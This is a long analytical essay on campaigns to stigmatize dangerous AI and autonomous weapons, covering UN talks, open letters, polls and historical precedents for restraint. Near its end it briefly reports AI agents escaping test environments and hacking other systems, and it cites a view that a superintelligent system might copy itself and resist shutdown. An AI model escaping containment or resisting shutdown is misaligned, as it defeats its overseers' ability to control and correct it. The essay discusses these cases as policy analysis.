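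Bush and colleagues nevertheless doubt that authoritarian governments will return to the open brutality of the Cold War. Many adopted elections and women's quotas to please Western donors, but then found them useful for dividing the opposition and winning support at home. Citizens have come to expect elections, and treaties are awkward to leave. On average, physical violence by authoritarian governments stayed fairly stable through 2024.

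That is reasonable evidence that the liberal practices had domestic sources, but the figures end before the largest cuts. They also measure physical violence, and Chaudhry's work suggests that governments had been turning to legal restrictions partly because using violence harmed them. If foreign disapproval caused much of that harm, violence against activists should now rise most in the countries that used to depend on American aid. If it doesn't, Bush and colleagues are probably right that the restraint comes mainly from within those countries.

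## What have campaigns to stigmatize dangerous AI achieved so far?

Most governments now support binding rules on autonomous weapons, and most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, no government has paused the development of more powerful AI, and the companies that build it are spending far more than when the campaigns against it began.

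### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and its allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. They demanded a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, according to Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of “killer robots”* (2013). These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricted napalm but not cluster munitions in 1980. They customarily decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, they could not agree on any steps towards new law. In a press release that UNA-UK republished, the campaign against these weapons accused a minority, including the United States and Russia, of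 using the consensus rule to thwart the majority. Opponents have also stalled the talks with procedural disputes. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, describes states that refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers from taking part. Bloomfield found similar tactics in the UN's disputes over the responsibility to protect.

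Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, when 164 states backed the first one (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023). In October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Support has hardly changed in three years, but states are now voting for a stronger text. The 2025 resolution, which disappointed the campaign, asked governments to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The 2026 resolution called on them to "advance to negotiations". The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution,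 joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against the 2026 one.

The number of governments that support the campaign depends on what they are asked to support. In early 2020, about thirty backed its call for a ban. By August 2026, the campaign counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument to "regulate" the weapons, in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Some of that growth surely comes from the milder demand, since a government can support regulation and still expect to keep most of the weapons it has. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted fewer governments, 76, in favour of moving to negotiations. That was still progress, because only 42 had joined a statement calling for this a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements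 work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). The convention's parties met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A Peruvian ambassador had proposed completing a draft of a binding protocol by 2028.

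The parties kept to the date but did not agree on a protocol. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and that Russia thought existing law sufficient. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol remained possible.

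The consensus rule does not fully explain this outcome. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, 65 of 128, can require the Secretary-General to convene a negotiating conference. Seventy of the 76 governments that Human Rights Watch counted were parties, so in principle they had enough votes. They could also have left the convention's talks and negotiated elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. They probably held back because they doubted the value of a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel.

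Meanwhile, armies have started using autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality" and warns that their use is spreading fast. The experts may still draft a good treaty by 2028, but it would come too late to be the pre-emptive ban campaigners asked for in 2013.

### Why the landmine campaign was a poor model

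The campaigners had good reason to copy the campaign against landmines, because some of them had worked on it and it had won a treaty within about five years. But the same method may not work against a different weapon.

Landmine campaigners argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument could backfire if used against autonomous weapons, because it implies that they become acceptable once they can tell the difference, which software, unlike a mine, might learn to do. Rosert and Sauer would rather campaigners argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, because that objection would hold however accurate the machine became.

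The two scholars also compared the campaign with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. Mines and lasers cause injuries that people recognise and dread, but autonomous weapons don't cause any particular kind of injury. Nobody can tell from a photograph of a wrecked house whether a person was steering the drone. Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, which makes it hard to draw the clear line that stigma requires. The phrase "killer robots" attracted the press, but it also made the problem sound like science fiction, which let opponents dismiss the talks as premature.

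They advised the campaign to ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, and to press for majority voting inside the convention before trying to leave it. The campaign now asks for rules on "meaningful human control" along with some prohibitions, and it has publicised the majority route. Norway, which had been fairly quiet, is now among the governments leading the push for negotiations, according to a pro-treaty group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. It is hard to know how much the new approach contributed to this, because governments were also seeing what such weapons could do in the war in Ukraine.

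The comparison covers two successful campaigns and an unfinished one but includes no failed one, so it can show how the campaigns differ but not which differences matter most. Adding the 1980 attempt to restrict cluster munitions would have helped, because it failed even though those weapons cause visible injuries.

### From a six-month pause to a call to quit

People who worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) have campaigned mainly through open letters. The well-known letters are a selective sample too, because letters that few people signed are mostly forgotten.

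In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He had criticised the letter and gave no sign of acting on it, although OpenAI's conduct alone might be counted as partial compliance.

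The letter may have had more effect on governments. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. But the popularity of ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, might have led to a summit anyway.

Later campaigners addressed governments from the start. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons. With less than four weeks left, no agreement is in sight. On 23 November, Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight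 within a year* (2026), so his deadline is already later than the campaigners'. Governments have also missed the 2026 deadline that he and the president of the Red Cross set for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lloyd Axworthy's deadline for the landmine treaty worked much better, probably in part because he was a foreign minister who could invite other governments to a signing.

The Future of Life Institute followed with the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. No government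 has adopted the prohibition, but the mix of signers suggests that opposition to superintelligence is not yet identified with one political side, which matters because norms tend to polarize once that happens.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made a more modest request than the other letters. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, so that governments could slow it down if needed. More happened after this letter than after the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government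 power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The employees may deserve credit, since the timing fits and executives need their staff more than they need the goodwill of Nobel laureates. But the models were also becoming much more capable that summer, and a public resignation from Anthropic in September drew a great deal of attention to the risks, so either could also explain the change. Internal messages from the companies would help separate these causes.

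In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded employees to go further and quit. If many respected researchers did so, working at a frontier company might start to carry a stigma. The autumn's best-known resignations came before his appeal, so it didn't cause them. His advice conflicts with the employees' strategy. Their letter carried weight because the signers worked at the companies, and a similar letter next year would carry less if the most worried of them had left.

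On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Of the campaigns so far, this comes closest to the naming and shaming that human rights groups practise. The organisers complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. By 24 November the organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures.

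Some of the signers are accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic is unsafe without wanting anyone to slow down, so not every signature supports a norm against dangerous development. Targeting Anthropic could also discourage other companies from making promises about safety, because Anthropic's promises left it open to a charge of hypocrisy. Less than three weeks after the statement, nobody can tell whether Anthropic has lost customers, staff or investors because of it.

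### Worried voters and record budgets

Campaigners seem to have had their greatest success with public opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

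Campaigners may not have caused much of this concern. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after both the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter, but it had not risen further by 2025, when it was 50%. Ipsos found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

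AP-NORC's question about speed and Quinnipiac's about survival also measure worry rather than stigma, so they don't show whether people think less of those who build AI. A person can be nervous about AI and still be proud of a daughter who gets a job at OpenAI. Polls on autonomous weapons have a similar limitation. Løvold cites one in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, but the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

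The language of powerful people has changed more than public opinion. In early 2023, executives of leading AI companies rarely asked for limits on their own work. By late 2026, several had supported a slowdown. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Such statements are a useful sign that a norm may be emerging, because leaders who have called something dangerous will find it harder to do it without explaining themselves. But an executive can also support a slowdown only if everyone else agrees to it, and continue the same work in the meantime.

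There are more binding rules than in 2023, but none forbids developing more powerful AI. The European Union has the strongest. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The letters can't have prompted the Act, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, although legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models later. In California, a political affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but a year later he signed a weaker law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. International commitments are weaker still. In the Paris Call of November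 2026, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk.

AI companies have mostly moved in the opposite direction from what campaigners wanted. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Much of this money pays for computers that serve existing customers, so the totals overstate what the companies spend on developing stronger models. Model releases are better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The model scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI had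 a model that roughly matched it by 17 November.

Companies have made one change that campaigners wanted, which is to allow more outside assessment. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies can still have confidential material removed from the assessors' reports. Outsiders will be better able to find dangerous behaviour, but nothing obliges either company to stop if they find it. A company can also easily withdraw its own promises, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its commitment to pause.

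### The moral case for going faster

Opponents of restraint have their own moral arguments, as Bloomfield would expect. The investor Marc Andreessen tried to stigmatize restraint in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down will cost lives and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Many people in Washington also argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them.

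The benefits of AI are real. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which *The Lancet* reported in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. However, that AI was built to read mammograms, so a limit on frontier models would not have affected it. Andreessen's argument is stronger for discoveries that only much more capable general systems could make, but it is hard to estimate in advance how many discoveries those systems would make or how many deaths they might cause.

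David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the campaign's newest allies. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that will protect them from competitors. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made a related objection to the 2023 letter, arguing that it would be anti-competitive for a government to impose a moratorium on a technology it didn't understand. Leading companies could benefit if licences and tests were too expensive for newcomers. But this doesn't explain why 1,100 employees, or most of the public, would want slower development, and a waiting period between models would mainly delay the companies in front. One way to test the charge against a bill is to check whether it would require anything of a small company working well behind the frontier.

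Other critics agree that AI is harmful but want different rules. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the pause letter dwelt on imagined future systems and neglected harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. In Bloomfield's terms, these critics are competitor entrepreneurs, and they divide people who might otherwise campaign together.

### Which failures are final

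Both causes have reached the agenda, so they have avoided the most common and least visible kind of failure. But some of their demands have already failed. The laboratories did not pause in 2023, armies have autonomous weapons, and governments have missed one 2026 deadline and will almost certainly miss the other.

A failed demand can lead to a weaker rule or a later success, so it is too early to call the treaty on autonomous weapons a failure. Governments declined to restrict cluster munitions in 1980. Thirteen years later, hardly anyone was campaigning against them, and a ban came only in 2008. The autonomous weapons campaign, thirteen years in, is in a much better position, with a draft text and about a hundred supportive governments. It will be reasonable to say the Geneva talks have failed if they end in 2028 with voluntary guidelines and the majority that supports a treaty does not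 pursue it in another forum.

The requests made from July to November 2026 are too recent to judge by their results. Congress has had only weeks to consider Amodei's proposals, and a company that wanted to respond to *Pacing the Frontier* would have needed more than four months to change its research plans. Governments have not yet agreed on a norm against dangerous AI, so it is also too early to tell whether they would sign one and then ignore it.

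Europe's AI Act is an earlier test of whether rules change what companies do. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over what a company does with a model before releasing it.

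## How far should the failures lower hopes for a taboo on dangerous AI?

The failures should lower hopes for a taboo on developing dangerous AI, because people who want one mostly cite technologies that the world did restrain. Those examples can't show how often restraint works. Some doubters make the opposite mistake by reasoning from the atomic bomb, which scientists feared and built anyway.

### Who wants a taboo, and who doubts it

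Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. One method she suggested was to stigmatize risky work. If people broadly condemned AI progress, she argued, this would influence which jobs researchers take, what companies allow and which laws countries pass, without the need for a world government. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, for example, although no treaty forbids it. As precedents, she cites valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering (large-scale intervention to cool the climate). She thinks worries about safety or ethics have slowed them drastically.

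Geoffrey Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) relies more heavily on stigma. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, predicted that lost jobs, disturbing sexual uses and AI-assisted violence would lead the public to see AI as evil. Researchers would then leave the field and investors would avoid it, which he thought could slow AI more than a formal moratorium. He considered AI researchers especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to prestige and can easily find other well-paid work.

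Miller's examples are less encouraging than he suggests. He mentions that many investors avoid weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, but all five industries are still large. He also told a reader that political attacks had crushed fields such as behaviour genetics, but in 2022 behaviour geneticists published a study of education that used data from about three million people. Stigma evidently made their careers harder but did not stop the research.

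Other proposals start with law. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites human cloning, inheritable genetic engineering, eugenics and biological weapons as things humanity chose not to pursue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or try to develop it. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, but acknowledges that the older treaty limits a threat that already exists. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act before another "warning shot", an accident that alerts people to a greater danger.

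Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to Miotti that "you can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." A commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance* considers a ban politically hopeless and thinks governments would probably implement it badly. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses a history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists built something they thought might destroy humanity. He finds their reasons so similar to AI developers' that he thinks someone will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is feasible.

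Tallarita also selected on the outcome, because he studied a dangerous weapon that scientists did build. Edward Teller, one of the physicists in his account, later proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

### Lists of what nobody built

AI Impacts openly says that its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks only for cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back out of concern for others.

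AI Impacts' first three case studies covered geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from them that social norms can be a powerful deterrent, especially when authorities can also enforce regulations. Geoengineering, for example, might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet scientists and activists had largely stopped even research into it.

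That case also shows that a norm dependent on a small scientific community can collapse when one respected member breaks it. For years, climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts thinks a bigger weakness in its evidence is that nobody knows how tempted anyone was. A cooler climate benefits everyone, so no single country or company could keep most of the gain. AI companies can charge for their products, so they face a much stronger temptation.

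The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks the usual bias is the opposite. He argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. He therefore thinks we underestimate how often governments and inventors hold back. His list of about 160 candidates includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet.

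Maas is surely right that many such decisions left little trace. But his list includes projects that failed because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or lack of interest, so only part of it is evidence about norms. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, though short range and heavy batteries would probably have been enough to cause it. Even with a longer list of abandoned technologies, we couldn't calculate how often people abandon tempting technologies, because nobody has an equally thorough list of the ones they went on to build.

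For one item on his list, there is a count of all the cases. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Between 71% and 76% of the programmes therefore left no lasting arsenal. However, the countries that kept their weapons include all the permanent members of the Security Council, and many that gave up had an ally's protection. A norm against dangerous AI would have to restrain the equivalents of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1949 as well as the equivalents of countries like Sweden, which gave up its programme.

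*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, suggests that the nuclear taboo may look robust because of survivorship bias, since we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. That bias applies to a war that would have left no observers. But we would know about a limited nuclear attack in Korea or Vietnam, so the absence of one is evidence of restraint, whatever the cause.

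The choice of comparison can therefore produce almost any answer. People who compare AI with electricity or the computer will expect no restraint, while those who compare it with human cloning will expect a great deal. The success rate for arms-control attempts is 61% or 30%, depending on how many failures the count omits. A fairer comparison would match AI on how much a country or company gains by going ahead, whether outsiders can see the work, and whether one holdout defeats the purpose. By these standards, the possession of nuclear weapons is probably the closest case. Its history is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete ban, but less so for anyone who would accept limits.

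### The children nobody cloned

Human reproductive cloning is the best precedent for stopping a technology early. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, 19 European countries signed a protocol against cloning people, and dozens of countries now forbid it. A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby but never offered proof, and as far as anyone knows, no cloned person has been born.

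These laws show that governments can ban something before it exists. But law only partly explains why nobody is known to have cloned a human, because the United States has no federal ban on human reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have done it there either. Animal cloning already has paying customers, with companies cloning dogs and horses for their owners, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

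Medical danger could explain much of this restraint. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die young or have serious defects. A dog breeder may accept such outcomes, but a doctor who caused them in human babies would face ruin even if nobody objected to cloning itself. A much older norm against dangerous experiments on people thus reinforced the taboo on cloning. Campaigners against dangerous AI could similarly appeal to the widespread belief that nobody should risk strangers' lives without their consent.

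The temptation to clone people was also weak. Grace suggests that reproductive technologies such as cloning could make a country more competitive, but a government that cloned its best physicists would wait decades for the results and might be disappointed. A reader of Miller's essay thought cloning was the closest parallel to AI but still a poor one, because cloning is a specialised technique with uncertain benefits, whereas every part of the economy uses computers. A form of cloning that earned money at every stage of research would better match AI companies' situation.

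Governments also found it hard to turn agreement on cloning into a treaty. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, which almost everyone supported in principle, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. After four years, the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The norm against reproductive cloning held without a treaty, but hardly anyone had much to gain by breaking it.

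### How AI differs from the precedents

Using a weapon usually leaves evidence, but developing AI looks much like ordinary computing. AI Impacts points out that people would soon notice a nuclear power plant under construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. *Keep the Future Human* has a partial answer. The only known way to build powerful general AI was to run enormous computations, so authorities could monitor the computers without judging each company's intentions. This would work less well if better methods reduced the computing needed.

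Campaigners against dangerous AI need to persuade only a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies, whereas the landmine campaign sought well over a hundred signatures. But each holdout matters much more. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste will consider two power plants about twice as bad as one, so a norm that prevents half the plants would address about half of that person's concern. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that restrained all developers but one might only delay the danger.

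Maas listed conditions that had made past technologies easier to abandon: a long wait before any profit, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he found all of these absent or weaker for AI. Recent polls show that public aversion has grown since then. The other two conditions have not improved, because several companies compete and they sell each new model.

Rival norms also have powerful norm entrepreneurs. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins", and proposed using that term for frontier AI, according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). It is hard to make a project shameful while the president of a critical state calls it a prize. Investors who consider technological progress a duty reinforce his message.

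Campaigners do have an unusual advantage in that some developers publicly agree with them, which whalers and landmine manufacturers rarely did. Bengio reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, but adds that their companies' actions don't match the speeches. He also gives a historical example of an offer of limits that failed. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control, but neither side would give up the race first. So even when the leading developer asks for limits, its rivals may refuse them.

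Self-interest could also support a norm against dangerous AI more strongly than it supported the bans on landmines or gas. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligent system might copy itself and resist being switched off, as a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, observes. A government that believed this would have little reason to want such a system. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy its owner belongs with other useless machines, which nobody has to be shamed out of building. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by convincing governments that the danger is real than by calling developers wicked.

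But some people apparently accept the danger and continue anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who considered the race inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Evidence of danger would not change their minds, though they might reconsider if they saw that rivals were also stopping.

### Five per cent, or ten

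An estimate in stages can make these considerations more precise. The numbers below are only illustrations, since no data could fix them.

| Stage | Chance, given success so far | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The norm reaches the agenda | 0.5 | 50% |
| The critical states adopt it | 0.3 | 15% |
| Developers change their conduct | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| The change lasts | 0.7 | about 5% |

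The final figure, the chance of lasting success, is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 5.25%. Once the norm has reached the agenda, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance doubles to about 10%. The campaigns against dangerous AI have arguably got that far, although a Security Council debate falls short of a treaty negotiation.

Each chance in the middle column must be conditional on the norm having passed all the earlier stages. For instance, 0.3 is the chance that the United States and China adopt a norm that is already on the agenda. Multiplying the overall chances in the right-hand column instead would count the early obstacles repeatedly and give about 0.03%, which is nearly 180 times too low.

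Estimating a conditional chance properly requires imagining a world in which the condition has been met. If the Chinese and American governments had both adopted a ban, something would have changed their minds, such as a terrible accident, and the same event would make their laboratories more likely to comply than they may seem today. But success at the second stage may also come at the expense of the third, because governments adopt a vague rule more easily than a strict one.

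The result is very sensitive to small errors. Raising every chance by 10 percentage points gives almost 12%, and lowering them all by the same amount gives about 2%. A pessimist can also lower the result by naming more stages, because even ten stages with an 80% chance each give 11%.

Multiplication misleads most when there is more than one way to succeed. In the table, governments adopt the norm first and developers then obey it. Developers could also change before any treaty, much as the United States stopped exporting landmines years before the ban. Many international norms began as domestic ones, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, so restraint might spread from one country's laws. Rivals could also restrain each other without any shared morality. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a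 rival a monopoly on power. That would prevent some dangerous development, though it would not be a taboo.

Suppose three other routes to restraint each have a 10% chance of success. If all four routes, including the treaty, are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 35%. But the routes share obstacles, such as distrust between Washington and Beijing, which could block a treaty, discourage national laws and keep companies racing. If all four would succeed or fail for much the same reasons, the chance that at least one works would be little more than 10%. On these illustrative numbers, the chance of some kind of restraint is therefore between 10% and 35%, and the chance of a true taboo is lower.

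### What a campaign adds

Campaigning can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, because its value depends on how much it raises the chance of success and how much good success would do. A campaign that raised the chance of a lasting norm from 1% to 5% would add four percentage points, while one that raised a popular cause's chance from 60% to 61% would add only one, even though the popular cause would succeed far more often.

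Once the norm is on the agenda, raising the chance of adoption by the critical states from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the table's chance of lasting success from 10.5% to 14%. That gain of 3.5 percentage points could justify a large effort if the norm would prevent a catastrophe. But the campaign might add almost nothing if governments would act anyway after the next accident.

Counting failed norms lowers the estimate of how often campaigns succeed, but it doesn't necessarily lower the estimate of how much campaigners contribute. In the study of agreements between American states, interest groups even looked more influential once the sample included failures.

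### How a campaign could backfire

A campaign can also do harm, and its advocates should subtract that from the gain. It could lead developers to hide what they are doing. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty against such weapons in the 1970s. AI Impacts gives this as the best example of a government doing in secret what others would condemn. AI companies already have a reason to say less, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly face investigation in Europe over incidents they disclosed themselves.

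Secrecy is also difficult for developers, who can't recruit openly for a hidden project or easily hide a large data centre. The Soviet programme nonetheless employed tens of thousands of people before the outside world understood its scale. Campaigners could reduce the danger by condemning concealment more harshly than accidents that a company reports, and by asking for legal protection for whistleblowers.

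Cautious people may be the first to leave a stigmatized industry. Miller observes that controversial fields end up with thick-skinned, disagreeable researchers, and the same would presumably happen in AI. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers put safety first, and stigma drove out 15 of them and 15 others, the laboratory would lose 30% of its researchers, but the share who put safety first would fall from 20% to 7%. Losing researchers would also matter less as companies automated more of their research.

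*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a summary of careers guidance, calls such jobs an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, though it warns that some roles could do substantial harm. Bengio, who wants safety-minded staff to leave, admits that they have better information and resources inside the companies than outside. But people who leave can continue safety work elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains why he was moving to the independent evaluator METR. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build safer AI. Whether departures help depends largely on how many such alternatives there are.

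Careful companies and countries might also slow down first. Grace reports this as a standard objection to slowing AI, and *Risk of AI deceleration* argues that restrictions would only change where progress happens and who controls it. That is too strong, because companies that had to move would lose staff, suppliers and time. Still, norms vary from place to place. Italy banned nuclear power while neighbouring France built dozens of reactors. A campaign that worked only in California might leave less careful developers in the lead, and it would be worth much less than one that also affected Washington and Beijing.

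Polarization is harder to reverse. One participant in a discussion of the informal poll *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* thought a backlash could slow or stop AGI as long as it was bipartisan. Opposition to superintelligence still crosses party lines in the United States, but that could change. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). If it attracts only his allies, Republicans may start to treat a pause as a left-wing cause. A Republican co-sponsor would therefore help more than another dozen supporters from Sanders's side.

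Campaigners may also turn bystanders against them by calling AI researchers evil before most people agree. Someone who knows and likes a researcher may conclude that the campaigners are the unreasonable ones. Some earlier movements criticized decisions and the executives who made them. That approach would be safer, though it could still alienate executives who now support limits.

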